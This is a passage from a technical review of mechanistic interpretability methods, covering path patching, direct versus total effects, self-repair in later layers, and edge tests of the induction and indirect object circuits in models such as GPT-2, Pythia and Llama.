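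If attention changes but the output doesn't, the formula above can be used to calculate how much the receiver's direct contribution should have changed, given the new attention weights and the old $\phi_j$. If the calculated change is small, the positions were interchangeable as far as these two tokens are concerned. If it is large, something later in the model offset the change.

For a query or key edge, the third row is a check on the experiment. A local change to a query or key can affect the output only through the receiver's attention weights, so an output change without an attention change means there was an error in the measurement or the intervention. The researcher may have recorded attention to one position while weight moved among the others, or averaged over prompts when attention rose on some and fell on others. The intervention may also have changed the sender for other components.

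The result in the fourth row is weak evidence against an edge, because other paths may carry the same information. Suppose two earlier heads both record that "Durs" came before "ley". Removing one head's contribution from the induction head's key may leave both the induction head's attention and the prediction almost unchanged. If instead two induction heads can each find "ley", removing the information from one head's key changes that head's attention, but the other head may keep the prediction intact. Redundancy before the receiver can therefore make both measures miss an edge, while redundancy alongside or after the receiver makes only the output measure miss it.

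### Separating direct from total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two definitions from causal inference to measure the role of later layers. The total effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the model's output when everything downstream responds to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the original run.

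The ordinary path-patching run gives an edge's total effect. Holding the outputs of all later heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation scale, at their stored values gives the direct effect of the receiver's changed output. The logits are then a sum in which only the receiver's term has changed, so the direct effect on a logit difference can be calculated without another run. In the second row of the numerical table, the direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect is −0.2, so the later heads contributed +0.8.

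Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$.

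The two effects can also differ without repair. When later heads rely on a head's output, removing that head makes them perform worse, and the total effect exceeds the direct one. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can happen in the same run, and the formula then gives only their net result.

Holding some later components fixed while the rest respond can show which of them are responsible, but it creates a combination of internal states that may not occur on any text. The direct effect is best understood as a way of attributing the change in output to different paths, because in normal use the model never runs with its later layers frozen.

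### How much later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt everything downstream.

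Two changes in later layers explained the gap. In the examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

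Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues saw the same effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

Removing an entire layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads, including every head of Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. To compare models, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, in several model families and sizes.

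At this finer scale the regularity disappeared. Removing the same head could take away most of its effect on one token, while on the next the model compensated fully. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head. An edge test on a handful of prompts can therefore give almost any result, and an average may not describe any of the prompts well.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 to it, and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. The logit falls to $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though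 they treat the figure as rough.

The choice of ablation affects how often the scale shrinks. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with outputs from other text shrank the scale on 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the head's mean output did so on 99%, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them. A test that replaces the output with zero can therefore create some of the compensation it measures.

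Individual MLP neurons also restored part of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

### Takeover or release

A later component can compensate for an ablated head in two ways, which imply different things about what the head was doing. In a takeover, a backup head does little until the first head is removed, then performs the same function. In a release, a later component was already counteracting the head and stops when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls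 by only $0.3x$.

In the first case, the head supplied $x$, so the total effect understates its part in the original prediction. In the second, the total effect is the fairer measure of the head's importance, because the head's net contribution to the normal run was $0.3x$.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that release is the general explanation. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons gradually between their values on a true statement and a matched false one, and measured the contribution of later parts of the model to the verdict at each step.

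The contributions of 68 of 81 later neurons and directions changed approximately linearly. If a later part switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Of the 68, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 passed it on. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed approximately linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

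This is good evidence that much apparent backup is a response already present in the intact model, but it doesn't yet establish a universal mechanism. The 81 candidates came from a search for directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", and the main experiments cover one task. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely, and their normalisation effect still has to be explained separately on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues found that the normalisation effect explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

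Their experiment also shows why "removing" a signal can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement goes far past the value for a false one, which amounts to an exaggerated "false" signal. Later components respond to that signal, and a researcher may mistake their response for repair of a missing one.

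Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with typical cosine similarities between −0.15 and −0.3. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup behaviour found in that model, and results on GPT-2 may not reliably predict how strongly newer models react to interventions.

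### Which responses hide the damage

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task and measured where the compensation came from. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, compensation totalled 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the correct name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and the final normalisation contributed the rest.

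They then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes and held selected later heads at their original outputs. "Harm" in the table is the fall in the logit difference between the two names, so a negative value means the model did better after the ablation.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Harm, all later parts free | Harm, backup heads held | Harm, backup and suppressing heads held |
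|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the output alone makes these heads look useless or slightly harmful, but freezing the later heads reveals almost the whole loss. In the two larger models, the harm with those heads frozen exceeds the contribution removed, so the components left free made things worse on balance. Freezing a few known backup heads therefore doesn't isolate the direct effect, and the result depends on which heads one freezes.

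Compensation can occur even when nothing is deleted. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 logits. Compensation can also hide the effect of an intervention that only weakens an edge.

### Recent comparisons of internal and output measures

Several studies from 2026 have compared an internal measure with the model's behaviour. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) provides the clearest case for looking beyond attention. It looks for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question shares no words with the relevant sentence. The usual method favours heads that attend to the token the model then outputs. The paper's method scores each position by its attention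 weight times its projection on the correct answer's logit, $A_{ij}\phi_j$, where $\phi_j$ uses $u_A$ alone instead of $u_A-u_B$. It then compares the scores in the relevant sentence with those in the rest of the text.

In one illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the "Yuki" logit. The second has a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to that logit.

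They tested each ranking by disabling its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and measuring ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The score fell from 0.401 to 0.000 with their ranking, and to 0.292 with the best of the usual attention-based rankings. Disabling random heads changed the score little.

Gema and colleagues also tested a version of their score that used only attention but kept the comparison with the rest of the text. This version brought the result down to 0.148, so about half of the improvement came from the comparison rather than from measuring what heads write. Across six models, the full score did better than the attention-only version in three, about equally well in two, and worse in Gemma-3-27B. The full score counts only direct contributions, so it can miss heads that work through later ones.

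Replacing a head's query with an average one changes where the head attends but not the values at each position. In experiments that disabled heads this way, what a head writes helped predict whether it mattered where the head attended.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a more extreme mismatch in Geneformer, a transformer whose tokens are the genes active in a cell. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. He then disabled the top-ranked heads and used AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well the model identified genes affected by switching off another gene.

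| Heads disabled | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 by attention | 0.704 |
| Top 20 by attention | 0.703 |
| Top 50 by attention | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Making the attention of the top heads uniform had no effect either. This suggests that a head whose attention resembles a regulatory network needn't be important for predicting regulation.

But the evidence about outputs is weaker than it looks. Kendiukhov reports the same AUROC, 0.704, for predictions made from layer 13's attention weights, so the score used to judge the ablations seems to come from attention too. If it does, disabling heads in layer 14 could not have changed it, and the study's exact null result for that layer is uninformative. Kendiukhov also found that disabling the heads ranked highest by attention changed the model's logits, an output measure, 23 times as much as disabling the same number of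 random heads.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* compares a different internal readout with the model's answer. Each prompt contains a passage in some language and a table that assigns a symbol to each language, and the model must give the right symbol. Replacing one attention layer's output with its output on a passage in another language clearly shifted the readout towards that language, but the model switched to that language's symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer produced that answer in 29 pairs.

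The readout was how highly a Jacobian lens ranked the language's name in the vocabulary. The lens uses an average linear map to estimate how a vector in the middle of the model would affect the final logits. Because the readout didn't use attention weights, the result doesn't show that attention weights in particular fail to predict behaviour.

Counting changed answers also exaggerates the difference between the two replacements. The attention replacement had about a seventh of the residual stream replacement's effect on the model's preference for the new symbol over the other wrong ones. This was usually not enough to change the model's answer.

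A large attention value may not even be an effect of the mechanism under test. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, added a learned term to the attention scores of a pretrained model, so that relations from a graph of concepts would guide its attention:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + B_G\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys, and $B_G$ contains the bias from the graph. With the bias on, the model gave 2.76 times as much attention to relevant concepts as to distracting ones, but none of its answers to 200 questions changed.

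The learned bias did not move attention appreciably, because it was about 10,000 times smaller than the ordinary attention scores. With the bias switched off, the ratio was still 2.76. Without this control, attention would seem to have moved without affecting the output. An edge test that omits the comparison with a normal run can lead to the same mistake.

### When attention is the better measure

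The output is sometimes less informative than attention. For example, if the claim is that a previous-token head determines where a particular induction head attends, the induction head's attention pattern tests this more directly than the model's loss does. Later layers can compensate for what the induction head writes, but they can't change the attention pattern it has already computed.

The masking can be severe. Wang ranked heads by their induction attention on repeated random text and replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their improvement from repetition, with the smallest reductions in GPT-2-large (3.6%) and GPT-2-medium (4.7%). If removing five whole heads has so little effect, the effect of removing one edge into one of them would probably be hard to detect in the loss, even though that edge could account for nearly all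 of the head's attention to the correct position.

These small losses don't prove that other heads changed their behaviour. Many heads in a large model may perform induction in parallel, so any five would be dispensable even if the rest didn't change. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be self-repaired, which fits this explanation. Parallel heads may also explain why the larger GPT-2 models lost least in Wang's experiment, although Gupta and colleagues found less repair in larger Pythia models. Wang removed the same number of heads from every model, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the contribution they removed.

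An attention measure can replace the output measure only for testing a claim about routing, meaning where a head attends. In GPT-2-large, a test might show convincingly that an edge directs an induction head to the right token, but the model might still predict almost as well without that edge.

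## Edge tests of the induction circuit

The textbook account of induction came from attention patterns and weights. When researchers tested it against the loss of a small model, it explained only about a third of the induction heads' contribution. Much of the rest depended on first-layer heads that the account leaves out.

### The circuit in the attention maps

The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, and was trained on ordinary web pages. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attend from a repeated token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. In the first layer, head 0.0 attends mostly to the previous token. These patterns suggest that 0.0 is a previous-token head, that 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads, and that the circuit should run from 0.0 into the keys of 1.5 and 1.6.

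This model is convenient for testing that claim. Apart from position information, an induction head's input is the sum of only nine terms: the token embedding and the outputs of eight first-layer heads. Position embeddings are used to compute the queries and keys but not the values, so no head can write a position into the residual stream. This rules out the alternative induction mechanism, which passes a position through the query.

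### Causal scrubbing of the textbook account

A causal scrubbing study from 2022 split the textbook account into a claim about each input of the induction heads:

- The value depends only on the embedding of the attended token.
- The query depends only on the embedding of the current token.
- The key depends only on what head 0.0 copied from the preceding token.

To test a claim, the researchers computed the claimed source from the original text and everything else that feeds the input from an unrelated text. The claim about the key was especially strict because even head 0.0's attention pattern came from the unrelated text, and only what the head read from the preceding token came from the original.

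Each test's score is the share of the rise in loss, from 0.160 to 0.213, that it undid on the tokens where copying usually helps. A score of 0% means that the claim being tested does no better than running both induction heads on unrelated text, and 100% means that the loss returns to its normal 0.160.

| Version of the account | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
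| Adds average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The edge from head 0.0 into the key, the best-known part of the circuit, did fairly well at 79%, while the query was the weak point. With all three claims imposed at once, the loss was about 0.194, closer to the loss with no working induction heads than to the normal loss. The test showed where the account was simplified. Specialists already knew that it was, since some members of Olsson's team had guessed the result roughly right when the researchers described the experiment to them.

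The first improvement came from accounting for heads that attend partly to the current token. Such a head writes a fixed transformation of that token's embedding, so an induction head can learn to read the token in this form as well as directly. The researchers therefore let the induction heads read the current token (for the key, the preceding token) through all eight first-layer heads, while still taking the attention patterns from the unrelated text. This raised the figure for the query from 51% to 76%.

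Letting the query and key depend on three tokens instead of one then raised the joint score to 76%. If the text contains "D", "urs", "ley" and later "D", "urs" again, two tokens match, which is better evidence for "ley" than one match. This result fits the corrected composition diagram of Elhage and colleagues.

The test's use of average attention caused the next problem. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a news text, for example, 0.2 attends to all the occurrences of "Democratic". Averaged over many texts, this looks like diffuse attention to everything, so a pattern taken from another text misrepresents what the head does. When the researchers left these three heads and 0.0 untouched in computing queries and keys, the joint score reached 91%.

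That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring more of the original input usually raises the score, and this version leaves what half of the first layer does largely unspecified. In the first layer, every copy of "Democratic" has the same embedding, so a head that attends to earlier copies writes the same thing as one that attends only to the current token. To test a more definite claim, the researchers rewrote the three heads for the query as if they attended only to the current token. They went back to the three-token version for the key and still recovered 86%. Treating these heads as attending only to the current token therefore changes the output little, even though their attention maps look very different.

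The last refinement concerned head 0.0, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokeniser had split the apostrophe into two pieces, and from "ve" the head attends partly to "I", skipping both pieces. It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, and borrowed attention patterns only from positions of the same type. This raised the joint score by three points to 89%. They describe the classification as crude because it groups together exceptions in which the head does quite different things.

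### Path patching and a second role for head 1.5

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the same circuit in what appears to be the same model, using the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out web texts. In their version of the textbook account, the key could depend on anything head 0.0 had read from any earlier position. This version explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect.

They also found that the induction heads read tokens through first-layer heads as well as directly. Adding those paths raised the value's score from 64.1% to 86.2% and the query's from 48.7% to 72.6%, but the key's only from 53.5% to 55.8%. In the same step, they had restricted the key to information from the immediately preceding token, and the small gain suggested that earlier tokens were useful too. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens and could supply that information. Using a three-token window for queries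 and keys raised the joint score from 48.6% to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, they compared the loss on each token of a newspaper article before and after the intervention. The restricted model did worse on pieces of names that had already appeared, such as "Bat" in "Batiste" or "Newport". They proposed that head 1.5 performs both induction and what they call parroting, in which the earlier appearance of a token counts as evidence that it will appear again, whatever came before it. The attention maps are consistent with this, since head 1.5 attends to certain names, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", from many places in a text.

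Parroting needs a different edge from induction because the key at "Newport" has to identify the token itself, a word of the kind that tends to recur, instead of the token before it. This information comes from the token's own embedding. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let head 1.5's key depend on the attended token itself, the joint score rose from 55.2% to 73.5%.

That gain is better evidence for parroting than the other result, which is that the account without parroting left a large average error, 0.777, on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text. But the induction heads also have a larger effect on such tokens, and the account explained 46% of it, about the same proportion as for all text.

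### Why the two studies give different percentages

| Input tested | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 51% | 48.7% |
| Key | 79% | 53.3% |
| Value | 90% | 64.1% |
| All three | 35% | 28.2% |

For the key, causal scrubbing tested the stricter claim but still gave the higher score, because the studies measured loss differently.

The causal scrubbing study compared mean losses, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the absolute change at every token before averaging. Suppose that cutting off the induction heads raises the loss by 1.0 on one token and lowers it by 0.6 on another, and that a partial account of the circuit gives a loss 0.3 too high on one token and 0.3 too low on the other. The mean loss is then correct, and the account scores 100%. Taking absolute values first gives an average error of 0.3 and an average effect of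 0.8, so the account scores 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 62.5%.

The choice of tokens also affects the scores. The causal scrubbing study used only tokens where copying tends to help, and its researchers note that scores fall when they include all tokens. On all text, the path-patching account also has to explain whatever else these heads do, including parroting. On the tokens where induction helps, the path-patching account with three-token matches scores 76%, the same as the three-token version in the causal scrubbing study. The two versions aren't identical, so the exact agreement may be luck, but it suggests that the choice of tokens explains much of the gap.

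Only the percentages can be compared between the two studies. On the selected tokens, the induction heads have a mean absolute effect of 0.907 under path patching. Losses can't be negative, so an effect that large is impossible if the mean losses are 0.160 and 0.213. The two studies must therefore have scaled or sampled the loss differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report two values for the total effect on all text, 0.702 and 0.432, without explaining the difference, so their percentages are more reliable for ranking hypotheses than as exact amounts.

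Both studies nevertheless point to the same two corrections: the induction heads read tokens through several first-layer heads, and they match on more than one token. Both tested whether the claimed inputs were sufficient and measured only loss, so neither shows how much the induction heads' attention would shift if only the edge from head 0.0 were removed.

### Removing heads and blocking attention in larger models

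In models with billions of parameters, researchers have mostly intervened on whole heads. In the influential paper *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by their induction attention on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

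One task was to label letter sequences. A sequence such as "X H X H", which repeats a pair, has the label "Foo", and a random one such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". The table shows accuracy after ten labelled examples, where guessing would give 50%.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction attention blocked in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
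| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction attention blocked in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B destroyed most of its ability to learn this task from examples, while removing random heads from the same layers did much less damage. The effect extended to some ordinary language tasks. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

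In the blocking experiment on the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout to stop the selected heads from attending to the labels, colons and line breaks that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, the colon after a new sequence could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. This reduced performance nearly as much as removing the heads, so most of what they contribute to the task seems to depend on that attention pattern.

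In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction pattern in 3% of heads did more damage than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads depend on the pattern. The difference may also come from the intervention itself, because a blocked head shifts its attention to other tokens, while a removed head contributes a harmless average output.

These knockout experiments don't test what determines where the heads attend, because knockout can't test edges into a key. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified induction heads by behaviour alone and that establishing the mechanism would require more.

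Bajaj and colleagues found a similar dependence when they asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to reproduce lists of 14 letters. Removing heads with high induction scores harmed recall more than removing random ones. In a separate test of which word a model predicts after a repeated one, removing high-scoring heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from all layers. Induction in these models seems to be spread over many heads at different depths, which makes a test of any single edge harder to interpret.

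### Previous-token heads in 2026

If induction heads get their keys from previous-token heads, removing the previous-token heads should stop induction. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token. Each of 2,000 prompts contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, then filler text and a second A. The model was correct if its top prediction was B.

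Xu selected heads by how much more they attended to the expected position than uniform attention would, and set their outputs to zero. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.25 (3 heads) | 0.00 (8 heads) | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.05 (3 heads) | 0.00 (9 heads) | 2.20 |
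| OLMoE | 4.80 | 0.00 (4 heads) | 0.30 (8 heads) | 1.30 |

The results go in the direction the textbook account predicts, but the intact models' accuracy was already near zero. Intact OLMo 1B gave 20 correct answers out of 2,000 (1.00%). Removing random heads as a control raised the count by 24, to 44, while removing the previous-token heads could have lowered it by at most 20. Accuracy may be low partly because a single matching token is weak evidence that a repeat has begun, especially if these models also rely on longer matches.

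The random controls give identical figures in the induction-head and previous-token experiments, although the two experiments remove different numbers of heads from different layers, so the previous-token experiment may have no properly matched control. Another problem is that in OLMoE, removing the random heads alone caused a fall of 3.5 points.

For Pythia 1B, the result of a control also depends heavily on the choice of random heads. In a related experiment that removed a larger set of heads, Xu repeated the control with eight new random selections. Accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, and the original selection had given 36.05%. The intact model's accuracy was 4%, so removing random heads can make it far better at the task, for reasons Xu could not identify. The intact accuracy evidently doesn't measure how much induction the model's heads can do. OLMo 1B's controls varied much less,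 between 0.75% and 1.95%.

A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture answered 16.1% of the prompts correctly, so its accuracy had more room to fall. Xu removed heads from this model one at a time. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by no more than 1 point. Other previous-token heads in the model, including one that is far more selective than these three, might supply the same information. These three might also mostly feed something other than the induction heads.

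Xu concludes that previous-token heads build the keys that induction heads use. The results of removing groups of heads are consistent with that but can't settle it, because accuracy would also fall if the previous-token heads mattered mainly through the induction heads' queries or through other heads altogether. Path patching into the induction heads' keys would distinguish these possibilities.

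Wang provides firmer evidence that a group of connected heads matters to induction. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads belong to a community of 30 heads in the map of connections computed from the weights. Replacing the outputs of all 30 with their averages removed 94.7% of the improvement in loss that the model gets from repetition. Replacing only those of the five clearest induction heads removed 60.8%, and replacing those of random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The other 25 heads therefore matter as a group, although each does little individually. The experiment doesn't show which of their connections carry the information.

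### Attention scores and ablation scores

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) compared an attention score with an ablation score for one induction head during Pythia-14M's training. The attention score measured the head's attention on repeated random tokens. For the ablation score, they set the head's output to zero on prompts containing a random sequence A B C followed later by A B, and measured how far the logit of C fell.

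The two measures rose during the same period of training. Both rose later when the researchers removed the training texts that most encouraged the head to form, and earlier when they repeated those texts. The attention score was therefore a good guide to when this head began to affect the output.

A related experiment shows that measuring only attention misses useful information. Chen and colleagues had identified the influential training texts by estimating how each text affected the head's direct contribution to the correct logit. When they used only the head's attention pattern instead, the texts they selected strengthened induction less.

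The agreement between the two measures may not extend to other heads or behaviours. In three code models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) measured how a finished or unfinished neighbouring function in the prompt affects what the model writes next. It then patched each head in turn to measure how much of that influence the head carried. The rank correlation between this effect and the head's induction score was 0.13, 0.04 and −0.01 in the three models, and the most influential head in each model had an induction score of zero. Heads other than induction heads carry most of the influence in these models, although following the example of nearby code may look like induction.

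### When the query needs an edge too

In the textbook account, the query doesn't depend on an earlier head, because the current token is visible. In a masked diffusion language model, however, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, every hidden position starts with the same embedding. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small models of this kind, with two or three layers and no MLPs, to see how they perform induction.

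In the first layer, one head writes the token to the left of each position into the residual stream, and another writes the token to the right. Second-layer heads then attend to a position with the same neighbours as the hidden token and copy the token there. The previous-token head's output therefore has to reach both the query at the hidden position and the key at the matching position.

Attention-level and output-level measures both support this. Catruna and Radoi split the induction heads' attention scores into contributions from each pair of senders. The largest contribution came from pairing a neighbour head's output in the query with the same head's output in the key. It added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, while no other contribution reached 2.4. For the output, they measured how much repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token. This increase was 3.5 to 4.7 nats when the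 repeat came after the original, and removing the previous-token head alone reduced it by 2.1 to 3.3 nats.

They also gave the models conflicting evidence, with one earlier passage that matched only the left neighbour of the hidden token and another that matched only the right. The models gave the two possible answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right neighbour, and removing the next-token head did the reverse. Each removal biased the prediction towards one source of evidence, which is a more specific effect than a general loss of accuracy.

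The window of matching tokens was again wider than the simplest circuit implies. The benefit of repetition was 2.28 nats with one matching neighbour on each side and 4.29 nats with two, and further matches added almost nothing. But the ablations were still global, so they disturbed the query and key edges together and couldn't show how much the prediction depends on each.

### Cutting the previous-token signal out of the key

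*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses an intervention that comes much closer to isolating the key edge. In the Dursley example, the first run sets to zero the value that "ley" would receive from the preceding "Durs" in every head, and stores the resulting keys at "ley", which lack the record of the preceding token. The second run substitutes these keys only when the later "Durs" attends to "ley". All other attention uses the normal keys. The values at "ley" remain intact, so the model can still copy "ley" if the later "Durs" attends to it.

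This intervention isolates the key much better than removing previous-token heads does. Because it covers every head at once, a second induction head can't compensate by using the same previous-token information through its own key. For the same reason, it doesn't test the edge between a particular previous-token head and a particular induction head. The information may come from several components or pass through an MLP on the way.

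The same study uses a variant of this test for "anti-induction heads", which retrieve the token before an earlier match instead of the one after it. The current token attends to its own earlier occurrence, and information about the token before that occurrence must reach the head through the value. The second step therefore replaces the values but not the keys, so the change can't affect the receiving head's own attention.

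## Edge tests of the indirect object circuit

The main induction studies judged edges by the loss alone. The indirect object circuit is better for comparing attention and output measures, because researchers have applied both to the same edges.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, because words other than names can also follow "gave a drink to".

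"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. It first searched for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on towards the input. Each step patched in activations from a copy of the sentence with the names replaced by three unrelated ones.

### The name movers

Patching the direct path from each head to the logits lowered the logit difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads give the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

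Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and passed it through a head's output-value matrix and the unembedding, which simulates the head attending only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads copy whichever name they attend to, so the model's answer depends on what directs their attention.

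### The edge into the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues set aside the name movers' keys because "Mary" comes before the model has information about which name will be repeated. That left the query at the final "to".

"Interpretability in the Wild" patched the path from each earlier head into the name movers' queries and let everything after the name movers respond. Patching the paths from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. This shows that the prediction depends on these edges, but not how. The name movers might have stopped attending to names altogether, which would lower the logit of "Mary", or attended to "John" instead, which would also raise the logit of "John".

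Wang and colleagues then patched all four heads into the queries at once. The name movers' attention to the first "John" rose, and their attention to "Mary" fell. These four are the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

The attention result and the copying test together explain the change in output. Without the usual signal in their queries, the name movers attend more to "John" and copy it. But the attention comparison covers all four senders together, so it doesn't show what each one does. Both tests also changed the queries of all the name movers together, so they could miss a name mover that responds differently from the others.

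### What the S-inhibition heads send

Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads send the repeated name, its position or both by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed one signal and kept the other. For example, swapping the first "Mary" and "John" reverses the position signal but leaves John as the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones in the same positions removes the original name signal but keeps the position signal.

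The table shows the logit difference between the original two names after each replacement.

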